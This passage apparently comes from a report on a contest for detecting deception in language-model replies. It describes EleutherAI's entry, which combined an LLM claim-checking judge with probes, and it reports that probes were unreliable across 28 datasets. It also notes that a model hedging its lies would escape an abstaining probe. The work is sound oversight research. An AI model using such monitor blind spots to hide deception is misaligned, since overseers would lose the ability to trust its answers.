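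EleutherAI's entry in the contest combined a probe with other evidence, but relied mainly on a language model that broke each reply into factual claims and judged the reply. The probe contributed only when the conversation involved tool use and the judge found no claims it could check. Adding the probe and a second signal, from the model's own assessment of its reply, raised the average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945, but the probe's share of this gain is unclear. The step that listed the claims also removed hedges, so a claim honestly hedged with "probably" could reach the judge as a flat assertion.

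Outside that narrow role, EleutherAI found probes unreliable. It tested five probes on 28 varied collections, and each probe gave significantly higher deception scores to honest answers than to deceptive ones on at least one collection. Combining several such probes helps only if the user knows where each one works.

A probe that abstains can avoid some of these errors. If the probe in the invented example abstained on hedged answers, and none of the deceptive answers were hedged, 65 of its 204 alarms (32 percent) would be right. It would leave 2,970 honest answers unscored. If a model hedged its lies, those would also go unscored, so a reviewer would still have to sample the hedged answers or check them in another way.
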